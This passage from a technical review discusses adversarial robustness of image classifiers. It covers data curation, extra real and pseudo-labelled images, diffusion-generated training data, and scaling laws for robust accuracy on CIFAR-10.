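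- MetaCLIP-400M used 400 million pairs, selected by matching captions to a list of concepts.
- MetaCLIP FullCC used the same approach on a larger scale, with 2.5 billion pairs.
- DFN-2B used 2 billion pairs that had passed a quality filter.
- EVA02 used 2 billion pairs drawn from two web datasets.

The table gives average attack success rates within each kind of attack, so lower is better:

| Attack | MetaCLIP-400M | MetaCLIP FullCC | DFN-2B | EVA02 |
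|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and brightness | 10.3% | 9.3% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Circles | 53.3% | 46.8% | 50.4% | 37.8% |
| Polygons | 37.2% | 35.3% | 37.9% | 29.7% |
| New backgrounds | 23.3% | 21.3% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 9.5% | 8.3% | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet-C | 28.9% | 24.9% | 22.0% | 15.4% |
| Overall | 27.1% | 24.3% | 24.0% | 18.5% |

The two MetaCLIP models are the same size, but one trained on about six times as much data. Its overall attack success rate was 2.8 points lower, equivalent to a drop of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data. This is close to the estimate from the separate fit and far above the 0.46 points from the joint one. The study also included two versions of BEiTv2 with the same architecture, one of which trained on an additional 14 million labelled images before its final training on ImageNet. Attacks succeeded against that version 20.1% of the time,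 compared with 25.4% for the other. More data probably matters more than the joint fit suggests, at least among otherwise similar models.

The best comparison for judging the effect of quality filtering is between MetaCLIP FullCC and DFN-2B, whose datasets are similar in size. The two models are nearly tied overall. DFN-2B is more robust to colour changes, background changes and image corruption, but less robust to circles and polygons. Under the most opaque circles, attacks succeeded on 87.7% of images against DFN-2B and 77.3% against MetaCLIP FullCC. MetaCLIP-400M, with a fifth of the data, also did better than DFN-2B under these circles, with attacks succeeding on 83.0% of images.

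Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the quality filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects, leaving few in DFN-2B's training data. They did not inspect the filtered data to confirm this. If they are right, the filter reduced the data's coverage while making it cleaner.

EVA02 has the best overall result by 5.5 points, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to combining data from several sources. They describe the four architectures as identical, but EVA02 uses a modified transformer design, and its image encoder was trained by another method before it was trained on captions. The comparison can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of the data. Even the MetaCLIP pair is not fully matched, since the study lists a different activation function for the smaller one.

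The four-model comparison by Zimmerli and colleagues supports the claim that data selection affects which attacks succeed, and that a filter can help against one kind of change while hurting against another. This is a weaker claim than their conclusion that curation matters more than volume. When the models compared had no obvious difference in architecture, stricter filtering gave almost no overall gain.

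### When the attacker can use the model's gradients

All six attacks in the ETH Zurich study are visible or fixed in advance, whereas PGD searches for the change that most harms a particular model. A model can resist the fixed changes because it has seen similar ones. Zimmerli and colleagues showed this with ResNet-50, a fairly small network. Under the most opaque version of one polygon mask, its accuracy on ten easy classes fell from 99.9% to 26.2%. After only three more epochs of training, with a fainter mask of another shape on half the images, it scored 87.2%, slightly above the 86.5% of the medium-sized DINOv2-B. The protection did not carry over well to masks in unfamiliar colours.

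Worst-case robustness matters for these encoders because developers often build them into larger systems without retraining them. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder stays frozen, so adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the whole system.

Recent white-box tests, in which the attacker can compute the model's gradients, show that large pretrained encoders remain vulnerable. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) attacked detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen encoders. PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against the detector that used DINOv2. The paper considers this relatively good and attributes it to the stability of DINOv2's features, but a security tool that fails up to 62% of the time under attack is not robust in practice. Attackers who knew the encoder but lacked full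 access to the detector succeeded about as often.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), PGD attacks on the image input lowered the accuracy of both open models tested. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision lost accuracy at small attack budgets, but the loss levelled off at around 10 points as the budget grew. Better performance on ordinary benchmarks did not reliably mean greater robustness.

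Gradient-based attacks may even reverse the advantage of larger models. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) added a defence to three sizes of DINOv2, used them to find defects in photographs of manufactured objects, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The smallest encoder, with 22 million parameters, did best. It also did best without an attack, but by a smaller margin. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes in the image as the changes pass through more layers. All three encoders learned from the same 142 million curated images, so the choice of data cannot explain the difference.

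## Adding more real images

An adversarially trained network usually does far better on its training images than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified almost all of its training images correctly under attack but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so the shortfall was mostly in robustness. Such a large gap between training and test accuracy usually means the training set is too small.

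### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues study a problem with two classes and $d$ input values. In the simplest version, every value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The learner flips the sign of the examples from the second class, averages all the examples and uses the result as the weights $w$ of a linear classifier. Its accuracy under attack is

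$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i-\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|}{\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Setting ε to zero gives the natural accuracy.

With $d$ = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 4.83, a single training example is enough for 99% natural accuracy, even though each weight is then 1 plus noise nearly five times as large. On an unaltered input, the noise in thousands of weights mostly cancels. But an attacker gains from the size of every weight, whatever its sign. The average size is about 3.9, so an attacker with ε = 0.25 can shift the score by 0.98 per input value. This nearly cancels the signal of 1, and robust accuracy is about 50%, no better than guessing. Averaging five examples shrinks the noise, which cuts the average size of the weights to 1.9 and raises robust accuracy to 99%.

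The general result concerns problems where σ is of the order of $d^{1/4}$, so that one example gives at most 1% natural error. For robust accuracy, the number of examples $n$ must satisfy

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d,$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Below the lower limit, no learning method of any kind does much better than guessing.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. The upper limit holds only for ε up to 0.25, so the factor $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is at most 3.5 before the constants, roughly in line with the five examples above. The theorem is more useful for showing how the gap grows with image size. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the gap would be about seven times as wide. But neighbouring pixels in real photographs are far from independent, so these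 figures cannot be used to predict how many photographs a network needs.

The gap also depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues analyse a second problem in which every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each attacked value back to +1 or −1 does not. Most pixels in MNIST digits are nearly black or nearly white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed to be robust. Rounding does not help in the same way with CIFAR-10 photographs, because their pixels are not mostly black or white.

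### Unlabelled images with guessed labels

Photographs are cheaper to collect than to label. Two groups showed in 2019 that most of the extra images don't need human labels. An ordinary classifier trained on the existing labels is vulnerable to attack but accurate enough to label new images for adversarial training. For the Gaussian problem, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) proves that one labelled example is enough if the learner also has about as many unlabelled examples as the labelled ones it would otherwise need.

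Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures that search engines had returned for tens of thousands of words. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled part of this collection, but most of the other pictures show nothing from its ten classes. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. It reached 96.0% natural accuracy.
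2. Train a second classifier to sort pictures into eleven groups, one for each CIFAR-10 class and one for everything else. The examples for the last group were a million pictures found with unrelated search words.
3. Remove near-copies of CIFAR-10 test images from the collection, which left 65.8 million of 79.3 million pictures.
4. For each class, keep the 50,000 pictures that the second classifier assigns to it most confidently.
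5. Label the resulting 500,000 pictures with the first classifier.
6. Train a new network with TRADES, filling half of each batch with original images and half with added ones.

The new network reached 89.7% natural accuracy, and 62.5% robust accuracy under a PGD attack tuned against it, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for the published TRADES model. AutoAttack later lowered the new network's robust accuracy to 59.5%. Both models' results have long been surpassed, but later work found a similar gain. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the best model trained with extra images had 65.88% robust accuracy, compared with 57.20% for the best one without them.

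Carmon and colleagues also tried ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset. It gave 96.4% natural accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with adversarial training. Distorting the existing photographs in more varied ways was no substitute for new ones. Masking out random squares, for example, gave 51.2% robust accuracy, less than the 54.1% that the same type of network reached when they stopped training early. They saw no robust overfitting with the extra images.

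The guessed labels were nearly as good as true ones. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. At a budget of 4/255, adding the extra images raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% with guessed labels and to 86.4% with true labels. On CIFAR-10, a labeller trained on only 8,000 images was enough to match the robustness of training on all 50,000 labelled images without extra data.

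Guessed labels were still better than none. When Carmon and colleagues used only the TRADES penalty, which needs no label, on the added images, robust accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 62.5% when they used guessed labels.

### When added images do harm

Uesato and colleagues filtered the same collection differently. They kept only pictures found with search words that matched the CIFAR-10 classes, ranked these by an ordinary classifier's confidence, and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 per class. *Uncovering the Limits* later repeated the experiment with a procedure modelled on Carmon and colleagues'. The table gives natural accuracy followed by robust accuracy under strong attacks. The networks and attacks differ, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

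| Extra images | Uesato and colleagues, 2019 | Repeat experiment, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92%, 52.58% | 84.85%, 50.80% |
| 100,000 | 86.04%, 52.64% | not tested |
| 200,000 | 85.85%, 53.35% | 90.95%, 57.29% |
| 500,000 | 78.34%, 48.99% | 90.68%, 59.12% |
| 1,000,000 | not tested | 91.00%, 58.89% |

In the 2019 experiment, going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images lowered robust accuracy by more than four points, to below what the network reached with no extra images. Uesato and colleagues blame pictures that don't belong to the ten classes. This is quite plausible, because Carmon and colleagues report that only about 590,000 pictures in the collection came from search words that appear in CIFAR-10. Such words are a poor guide to what a picture shows. If Uesato and colleagues used a similar list, taking 500,000 pictures meant keeping almost everything it returned, and the confidence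 ranking could filter out very little.

Irrelevant pictures may not be the only cause. Uesato and colleagues also found that their network did badly even on its training images once the dataset was large, which suggests that the network was too small or was not trained for long enough. With 200,000 extra images, increasing the network from 34 layers to 106 raised robust accuracy from 53.35% to 56.30%.

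The 2020 result is weak evidence of harm. Robust accuracy fell by 0.23 points between 500,000 and a million images, but repeated training runs typically differed by about 0.25 points, so the second 500,000 images probably had no effect. The choice of filter mattered more. Reselecting 500,000 images with another classifier gave 59.12%, compared with 58.41% for the set that Carmon and colleagues had published.

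Carmon and colleagues tested whether relevance matters by replacing part of their filtered set with random pictures from the collection, keeping the total at 500,000 extra images. Entirely random pictures barely helped adversarial training, but they didn't hurt it. The gain was still noticeable when half the pictures came from the filtered set, and at 80% it was close to the gain from the full filtered set. Even in the filtered set, many "frogs" and "deer" were something else.

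The two experiments are compatible if irrelevant pictures mostly waste training time. This does little harm when the network is large enough and trains for long enough, but a network that already fits its data poorly has less capacity left for the relevant pictures.

### When more data favours the ordinary model

More data can also help an ordinary classifier more than a robust one. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study the difference between the two classifiers' losses on unaltered inputs. The data is again Gaussian, the classifiers' weights cannot exceed a fixed size, and the loss falls steadily as the score for the correct class rises.

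Under these assumptions, adversarial training averages each measurement over the training examples, with signs flipped for one class, and uses the measurement only if this average exceeds ε. Ordinary training uses every measurement and only needs the average to have the right sign.

Suppose a measurement has a true average of 1, noise with standard deviation 2, and an attacker with ε = 1.2. Adversarial training uses the measurement in the right direction only if the sample average happens to exceed 1.2, which occurs 42% of the time with 4 examples, 16% with 100, and 2% with 400. Ordinary training uses it in the right direction 84% of the time with 4 examples and practically always with 400. More data therefore makes the robust model more likely to ignore a measurement that predicts the class, and the gap between the two models keeps growing. If ε is 0.8 instead, the robust model eventually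 learns to use the measurement, so the gap first widens and then closes.

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, show that when the attacker is strong, more data can raise the robust model's own loss on unaltered inputs. They prove a similar result for a small two-dimensional problem, counting errors directly. They also report that against a medium-strength attacker, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added. That last result is doubtful for the Gaussian problem. When ε is below the true average, the rule above implies that more data only makes the model more likely to use the measurement correctly, so its loss should never rise.

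On CIFAR-10, extra images have narrowed the gap in natural accuracy between ordinary and robust networks. Carmon and colleagues found that the extra images raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4% and the robust network's from 84.9% to 89.7%, cutting the gap from about 11 points to 7. The theory may still describe individual features, since no amount of data will make a robust model rely on patterns that the attacker can reverse.

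### Choosing a fifth of the extra images

The filters above keep the pictures that a classifier finds easiest to recognise. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, start with the 500,000 pictures that such a filter selected and look for the ones closest to the boundary between classes. Their best method works as follows:

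1. Pass every picture through the ordinary classifier that guesses the labels, and record the values in its last layer before the output.
2. Group these values into clusters with k-means, a standard method that places each cluster's centre at the average of its members.
3. For each picture, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest. A small difference suggests that the picture lies between two classes.
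4. Fill a share β of the selection with the pictures that have the smallest differences, and the rest with pictures farther from the boundary.

The last step matters because a selection made up only of boundary pictures led to overfitting. The best β was 0.4 in a CIFAR-10 test with generated images and 0.6 on SVHN. These are the CIFAR-10 results with real extra images:

| Extra images used | Natural accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
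|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 55.4% | 49.2% | 10.7 hours |
| 10%, random | 85.2% | 56.0% | 52.4% | 14.3 hours |
| 10%, selected | 87.2% | 58.2% | 55.3% | 14.8 hours |
| 20%, random | 87.1% | 57.5% | 54.2% | 14.3 hours |
| 20%, selected | 88.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 14.8 hours |
| All | 89.7% | 62.5% | 58.6% | 28.5 hours |

Training on a selected fifth of the images takes about half as long as training on the full set and comes within a point of its accuracy under AutoAttack. It beats training on a random fifth by 3.6 points. On SVHN, a selected tenth of the extra images gave 75.2%, compared with 75.3% for all of them and 73.0% for a random tenth.

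The time saving comes from training for fewer epochs. Ghosh and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the size of the dataset, and they trained on the full set for about 200 epochs but on the selections for about 100. When they stopped training on the full set at epoch 100, the model reached 57.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as the model trained on the selected fifth. A developer who already has all 500,000 images could therefore save as much time by stopping early. Selection still reduces the number of images to store, and it beat the shortened run by 1.3 points when the extra images were generated.

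Unlike GAIRAT, which also favours images near the boundary, this method remains robust against AutoAttack. One likely reason is that the first filter removes most of the ambiguous images, so the remaining images near the boundary are mainly unusual but recognisable. How these images are selected also matters. Choosing those with the lowest prediction confidence gave 54.5% at the 20% level, hardly better than random selection. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this criterion tends to select noisy outliers.

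Their medical test is much less informative. They trained on chest X-rays labelled for COVID-19 and drew extra images from another collection. Robust accuracy was 53% with a random tenth of the extra images, 56% with a selected tenth and 58% with all of them. The test set held only about 170 X-rays, so the three-point gap between the random and selected tenths is about five images. Since half of the X-rays were positive, guessing would score 50%.

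### Trading relevance, label accuracy and volume

The Gaussian problem allows a rough comparison of the three. Let α be the share of added examples that are relevant, and $e$ the share of those whose guessed label is wrong. Irrelevant examples add only noise to the average, while each wrong label cancels a correct one. The analysis by Carmon and colleagues implies that the signal shrinks by a factor of $\alpha(1-2e)$, so the number of added examples needed for a given robust accuracy grows roughly as

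$$\tilde n \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\alpha^2(1-2e)^2}.$$

If half the examples are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many in total. Wrong labels on 10% of relevant examples raise the requirement by only 56%, but wrong labels on 25% quadruple it. Enough data can make up for either problem, but the amount required rises steeply as the problem gets worse.

Adversarial training similarly tolerates wrong labels on added real images. Uesato and colleagues trained on 4,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus 16,000 more, some of which they gave random wrong labels. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels among the added images rose from 1% to 20%. With half of them wrong, it fell by less than 10 points and was still 8 points higher than without the added images. Label noise did more damage in *Nrat*, but there the wrong labels replaced correct ones in a fixed dataset.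 The two results are compatible because a mislabelled extra image can be better than no image and still worse than a correctly labelled one.

The relevance of the added images seems to matter more than having their true labels. In another test, Uesato and colleagues started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added 32,000 more. Under a fairly weak 20-step attack, robust accuracy was 55.5% when the added images came from CIFAR-10 with their true labels, 54.1% when the labels were guesses, and 48.6% when the images came from the filtered web collection instead. Even so, adding the web images raised robust accuracy by about 16 points compared with using the 4,000 labelled images alone.

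The supply of relevant images limits how much real data developers can add. Carmon and colleagues judged that little more than 500,000 pictures in their collection were suitable, about 0.6% of the total. At that rate, finding 5 million would take a collection of about 800 million. Web datasets of that size exist, including several used to train the models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested. But the returns diminish quickly. In Carmon and colleagues' tests, the first 100,000 extra pictures brought about half the gain of all 500,000, and adversarial training takes a lot of computation for every image. Developers can also get around the shortage by generating images, since they can train the generator on the target dataset itself.

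## Training on generated images

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers now train mainly on generated images. The generator learns only from the 50,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 training set, so this adds no new real data. Even so, generated images have raised robust accuracy further than extra web photographs did.

### The recipe

Most current work follows the recipe that Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. For CIFAR-10 it goes like this:

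1. Train a diffusion model on the 50,000 photographs and their labels. The model learns to remove noise from an image of a given class.
2. Start from pure noise, choose a class and remove the noise in 20 steps. Repeat this until there are 5 million images, each labelled with its chosen class.
3. Score every image with an ordinary classifier and keep the highest-scoring fifth of each class, 1 million images in all. For larger sets, Wang and colleagues skip this step and keep everything.
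4. Fill 30% of each training batch with photographs and 70% with generated images. For larger sets, the split is 20% to 80%.
5. Train a new network on this mixture with TRADES, attacking both kinds of image in the same way.

An epoch still consists of 50,000 images, of which 35,000 are now generated. A larger generated set therefore doesn't lengthen training, but the network sees each generated image less often.

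### How old photographs can yield new training data

All the information about cats in a generated image comes from the photographs used to train the generator or from the generator's design. Any gain from training on generated images therefore has to come from making better use of the same photographs. An adversarially trained network memorises much of its training set, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

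Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, argue that useful extra images must resemble the real ones without duplicating them. Ordinary alterations, such as cropping a photograph or blending it with another, produce images that are too close to the original. To measure this, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 altered or generated images and found each one's nearest neighbour among the training photographs, the test photographs and the other images in the same set. For 90% of the blended photographs, the nearest neighbour was a training photograph. For images from the diffusion model DDPM, it was a training photograph in 29% of cases, a test photograph in 29% and another generated image in 42%. The equal shares for training and test photographs suggest that DDPM did not mostly copy its training set, since copies would be closer to training photographs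 far more often.

They also tried a deliberately crude generator, a Gaussian fitted to the 5,000 photographs of each class. They drew 100,000 samples per class, which look like blurry patches of colour. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points when these samples made up a fifth of each batch, but fell when they made up more than half.

Gowal and colleagues explain this with a set of sufficient conditions. A network with unlimited capacity could learn everything it needs from generated images if the labels are correct for realistic images, the generator never produces adversarial examples, and every realistic image has some chance of appearing. The generator may also produce any number of unrealistic images, because the network can learn those too. A network with limited capacity needs the generated images to follow the same distribution as the real ones, because learning blurry patches would use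 up capacity it needs for realistic images.

An experiment by Gowal and colleagues supports this. They treated images from one generator, BigGAN, as the real data and trained networks of different sizes on a mixture of 99% blurry patches and 1% BigGAN images from all ten classes. The largest network was 17 points more robust than the smallest.

The labels on generated images need not be very accurate. DDPM generates images without a chosen class, so Gowal and colleagues labelled its images with an ordinary classifier. Labels from a classifier with 95.7% accuracy led to 60.73% robust accuracy, and labels from one with 74.5% accuracy led to 58.15%. Both results beat the 54.44% that the same network averaged without generated images. Adversarial training similarly tolerated wrong labels on extra web photographs.

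With 100 million DDPM images and a large network, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the same type of network without generated images. This was within half a point of the best result then available with extra real photographs. Generated images were also more practical, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it over offensive content.

### Which generator helps most?

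FID, the usual measure of realism, is unreliable for comparing different types of generator. Gowal and colleagues trained the same network with a million images from each of five generators. In the table below, coverage is the share of test photographs matched at least once when each of 10,000 generated images is matched to its closest test photograph.

| Generator | FID | Coverage | Robust accuracy |
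|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian for each class | 117.62 | 12.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 33.8% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 39.1% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 48.3% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 49.1% | 60.73% |

Cutting FID from 118 to 14 gained only 0.6 points, and StyleGAN2 did worse than DDPM despite its better FID. Coverage ranks all five generative models in the right order, but StyleGAN2 and DDPM have such similar coverage that it can hardly explain the 2.6-point gap between them.

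Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, looked for a better predictor. They define a classifier's average robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. They prove that this average can't differ between real and generated images by more than the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the generated images of each class to turn them into the real ones. Nobody can readily compute this distance from samples, so they use a substitute called ARC:

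$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon - \tfrac12\right) d\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathrm{Racc}_\varepsilon$ is the accuracy of the best possible detector of generated images when an attacker may alter every image within a budget ε. In practice, Sehwag and colleagues adversarially train a separate detector for each of several budgets, plot accuracy against budget and measure the area between the curve and the 50% line. Without an attack, even a four-layer network detects nearly all the output of every generator they tried, so ordinary detection accuracy can't be used to rank the generators. Under attack, accuracy falls to chance at a small budget if the generated images are close to the real ones.

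To test ARC, they adversarially trained an 18-layer network on a million images from one generator at a time, with no photographs at all:

| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 4.30 | 1.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 12.61 | 1.43 | 33.4% |
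| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven correctly, whereas FID ranks WGAN-ALP last when it actually comes third. The same network reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real photographs, so a million DDPM images were better training data than the photographs DDPM had learned from.

The theory supports ARC less strongly than this table does. Sehwag and colleagues prove that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a large ARC shows that two sets of images are far apart, but a small one doesn't prove that they are close, which is what a developer would want to know. The evidence for ARC therefore comes mainly from seven generators and one dataset. Computing ARC also requires adversarial training of several detectors, while FID needs only one pass through an existing network.

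### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with a newer diffusion model called EDM. They varied its image quality by changing the number of denoising steps, then trained the same network on a million images each time. They also compared the usual EDM, which generates images of a chosen class, with a version that generates images of any class, which a classifier then labels.

| Type of EDM | Steps | FID | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
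|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class chosen | 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |
| Class chosen | 10 | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| Class chosen | 20 | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Class chosen | 40 | 1.88 | 91.03% | 63.03% |
| Any class | 5 | 37.78 | 88.00% | 57.19% |
| Any class | 10 | 2.64 | 89.40% | 61.92% |
| Any class | 20 | 1.96 | 89.76% | 62.45% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that, among images of the same type, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy. Most of the gain comes from improving very bad images. Lowering FID from 35.54 to 2.48 adds five points, while lowering it further to 1.82 adds only half a point, though that is still more than the 0.12 points by which five repeated runs varied. FID is again misleading when comparing the two types. Images generated without a chosen class at FID 1.96 gave lower robust accuracy than images of a chosen class at 2.48, presumably because of the labels.

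With a million generated images and the same type of network, training on DDPM images gave about 60.7% robust accuracy, and training on EDM images gave 63.35%. About 0.9 points of this difference disappear when a classifier also labels the EDM images, so better images don't explain the whole gain.

Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 by training a larger network for 2,000 epochs with 50 million generated images. The previous best results without extra real data were 66.11% and 34.64%.

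### A formula for network size, volume and FID

Bartoldson and colleagues turned these observations into scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs to predict the results of larger ones. They made seven generated versions of CIFAR-10. Five came from EDM, stopped after different numbers of steps, and two from newer diffusion-type generators:

| Generator | Steps | FID |
|---|---|---|
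| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 |
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 |

They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million of these images, using no photographs and showing almost every image just once. For each run they recorded the TRADES loss on attacked test photographs. With image quality defined as 1/FID, and with the fitted constants filled in, their main formula is

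$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. The last term is a floor that neither can lower. A separate line fitted to the same experiments converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is slightly weaker than AutoAttack:

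$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

At FID 0, the floor is 0.48, which corresponds to 90% accuracy. At FID 1.76, it is 0.56, or about 83% accuracy. For the seven-step images, which have an FID of 6.79, it is 0.48 × 7.79^0.16, or about 0.67. A network of unlimited size trained on unlimited images of this kind would reach only about 76% accuracy.

The formula also implies that image quality matters more as the number of images grows. These are its predictions for a network with 267 million parameters, the size that Wang and colleagues used for their best results:

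| Images | FID 1.65 | FID 6.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 63% | 59% |
| 100 million | 71% | 65% |

Using twenty times as many images adds eight points when the images are good and six when they are worse. The gain is smaller for worse images because the negative exponent in the second term leaves less of the loss for extra images to remove when FID is high.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the basic constants to 40 runs with their best generator, then fitted the two exponents on (1 + FID) to runs at FIDs of 1.82, 2.48 and 6.79. The result also predicted the runs at 1.76 and 14.26, which they had held back. It fits poorly once the worst images, at 35.54, are included. They therefore fitted a more complicated formula to all seven sets:

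$$L = \frac{6.0}{N^{0.24}} + \left(\frac{7000}{D} + (0.007\,\mathrm{FID})^{0.6/0.22}\right)^{0.22} + 0.52 + 0.04\ln(1+\mathrm{FID}).$$

In this version, extra images stop helping sooner when their quality is poor. However large $D$ becomes, the middle term never falls below $(0.007\,\mathrm{FID})^{0.6}$. At FID 1.76 this adds 0.07, so the floor is about 0.63 and the highest possible accuracy is about 78%, compared with 83% in the other version. The limit drops from 76% to 69% at FID 6.79, and even at FID 0 it drops from 90% to 87%. Both formulas fit the good generators well, but their accuracy limits differ by several points.

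Bartoldson and colleagues use FID 0 to represent an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images, but exact copies of the training photographs would also score zero. FID measures quality in their seven sets of images because the sets all come from closely related generators. Their formula would probably be inaccurate for StyleGAN2, whose images have a better FID than DDPM's but are less useful.

### The record, and the cost of going further

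The scaling laws imply that, with good images, a developer should increase network size and the number of images at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large for its training set. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third as large on more images and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point higher.

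Their best network has 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, with one photograph added for every seven generated images. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% natural accuracy. The main formula predicts about 74% robust accuracy for a network and dataset of this size.

Another network, trained on 300 million generated images and no photographs, reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% natural accuracy, which was also higher than the previous record. All three generators had learned from photographs, so this result doesn't show that photographs are unnecessary. The record network trained on more samples as well as on photographs, so the two-point gap between the networks can't be attributed to the photographs alone.

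Bartoldson and colleagues also put human performance near 90%, because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record took a little over $10^{21}$ operations. Better training methods or network designs could change this estimate, because the constants in the formula describe one type of network and one training procedure.

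The record-holding network was still first in 2026 on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy under the strongest known attack. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey published in October, also calls it the state of the art. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%, but its accuracy falls to 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model based on the AutoAttack score alone.

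The leaderboard also shows how much the field now relies on generated images, since each of the ten highest entries trained on them or builds on a network that did:

| Training images | Best entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 58.09% |
| With extra real photographs | 66.56% |
| With generated images | 73.71% |

The networks behind these figures differ in size and training time, so the gaps overstate the effect of the data. The entry with extra real photographs comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021). Researchers have had little reason to repeat that experiment with current methods because the photographs came from the withdrawn collection. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 result of Wang and colleagues still leads, at 42.66%.

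### Using the diffusion model as a guide

A diffusion model can also help by guiding which features the classifier learns. Huang and colleagues add this step to the standard recipe and call it diffusion representation alignment. To remove noise well, a diffusion model has to recognise what is in the image, so its internal activations contain information about the image's content. A simple classifier built on those activations resists small attacks better than an ordinary network, though not nearly as well as an adversarially trained one.

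During adversarial training, Huang and colleagues add a little noise to each unaltered image, pass it through the frozen diffusion model and record the activations. They then train the classifier so that its own features for the attacked image match them:

$$L = L_{\text{AT}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}\bigl(g(h(x+\delta)),\,h_{\text{diff}}(x)\bigr).$$

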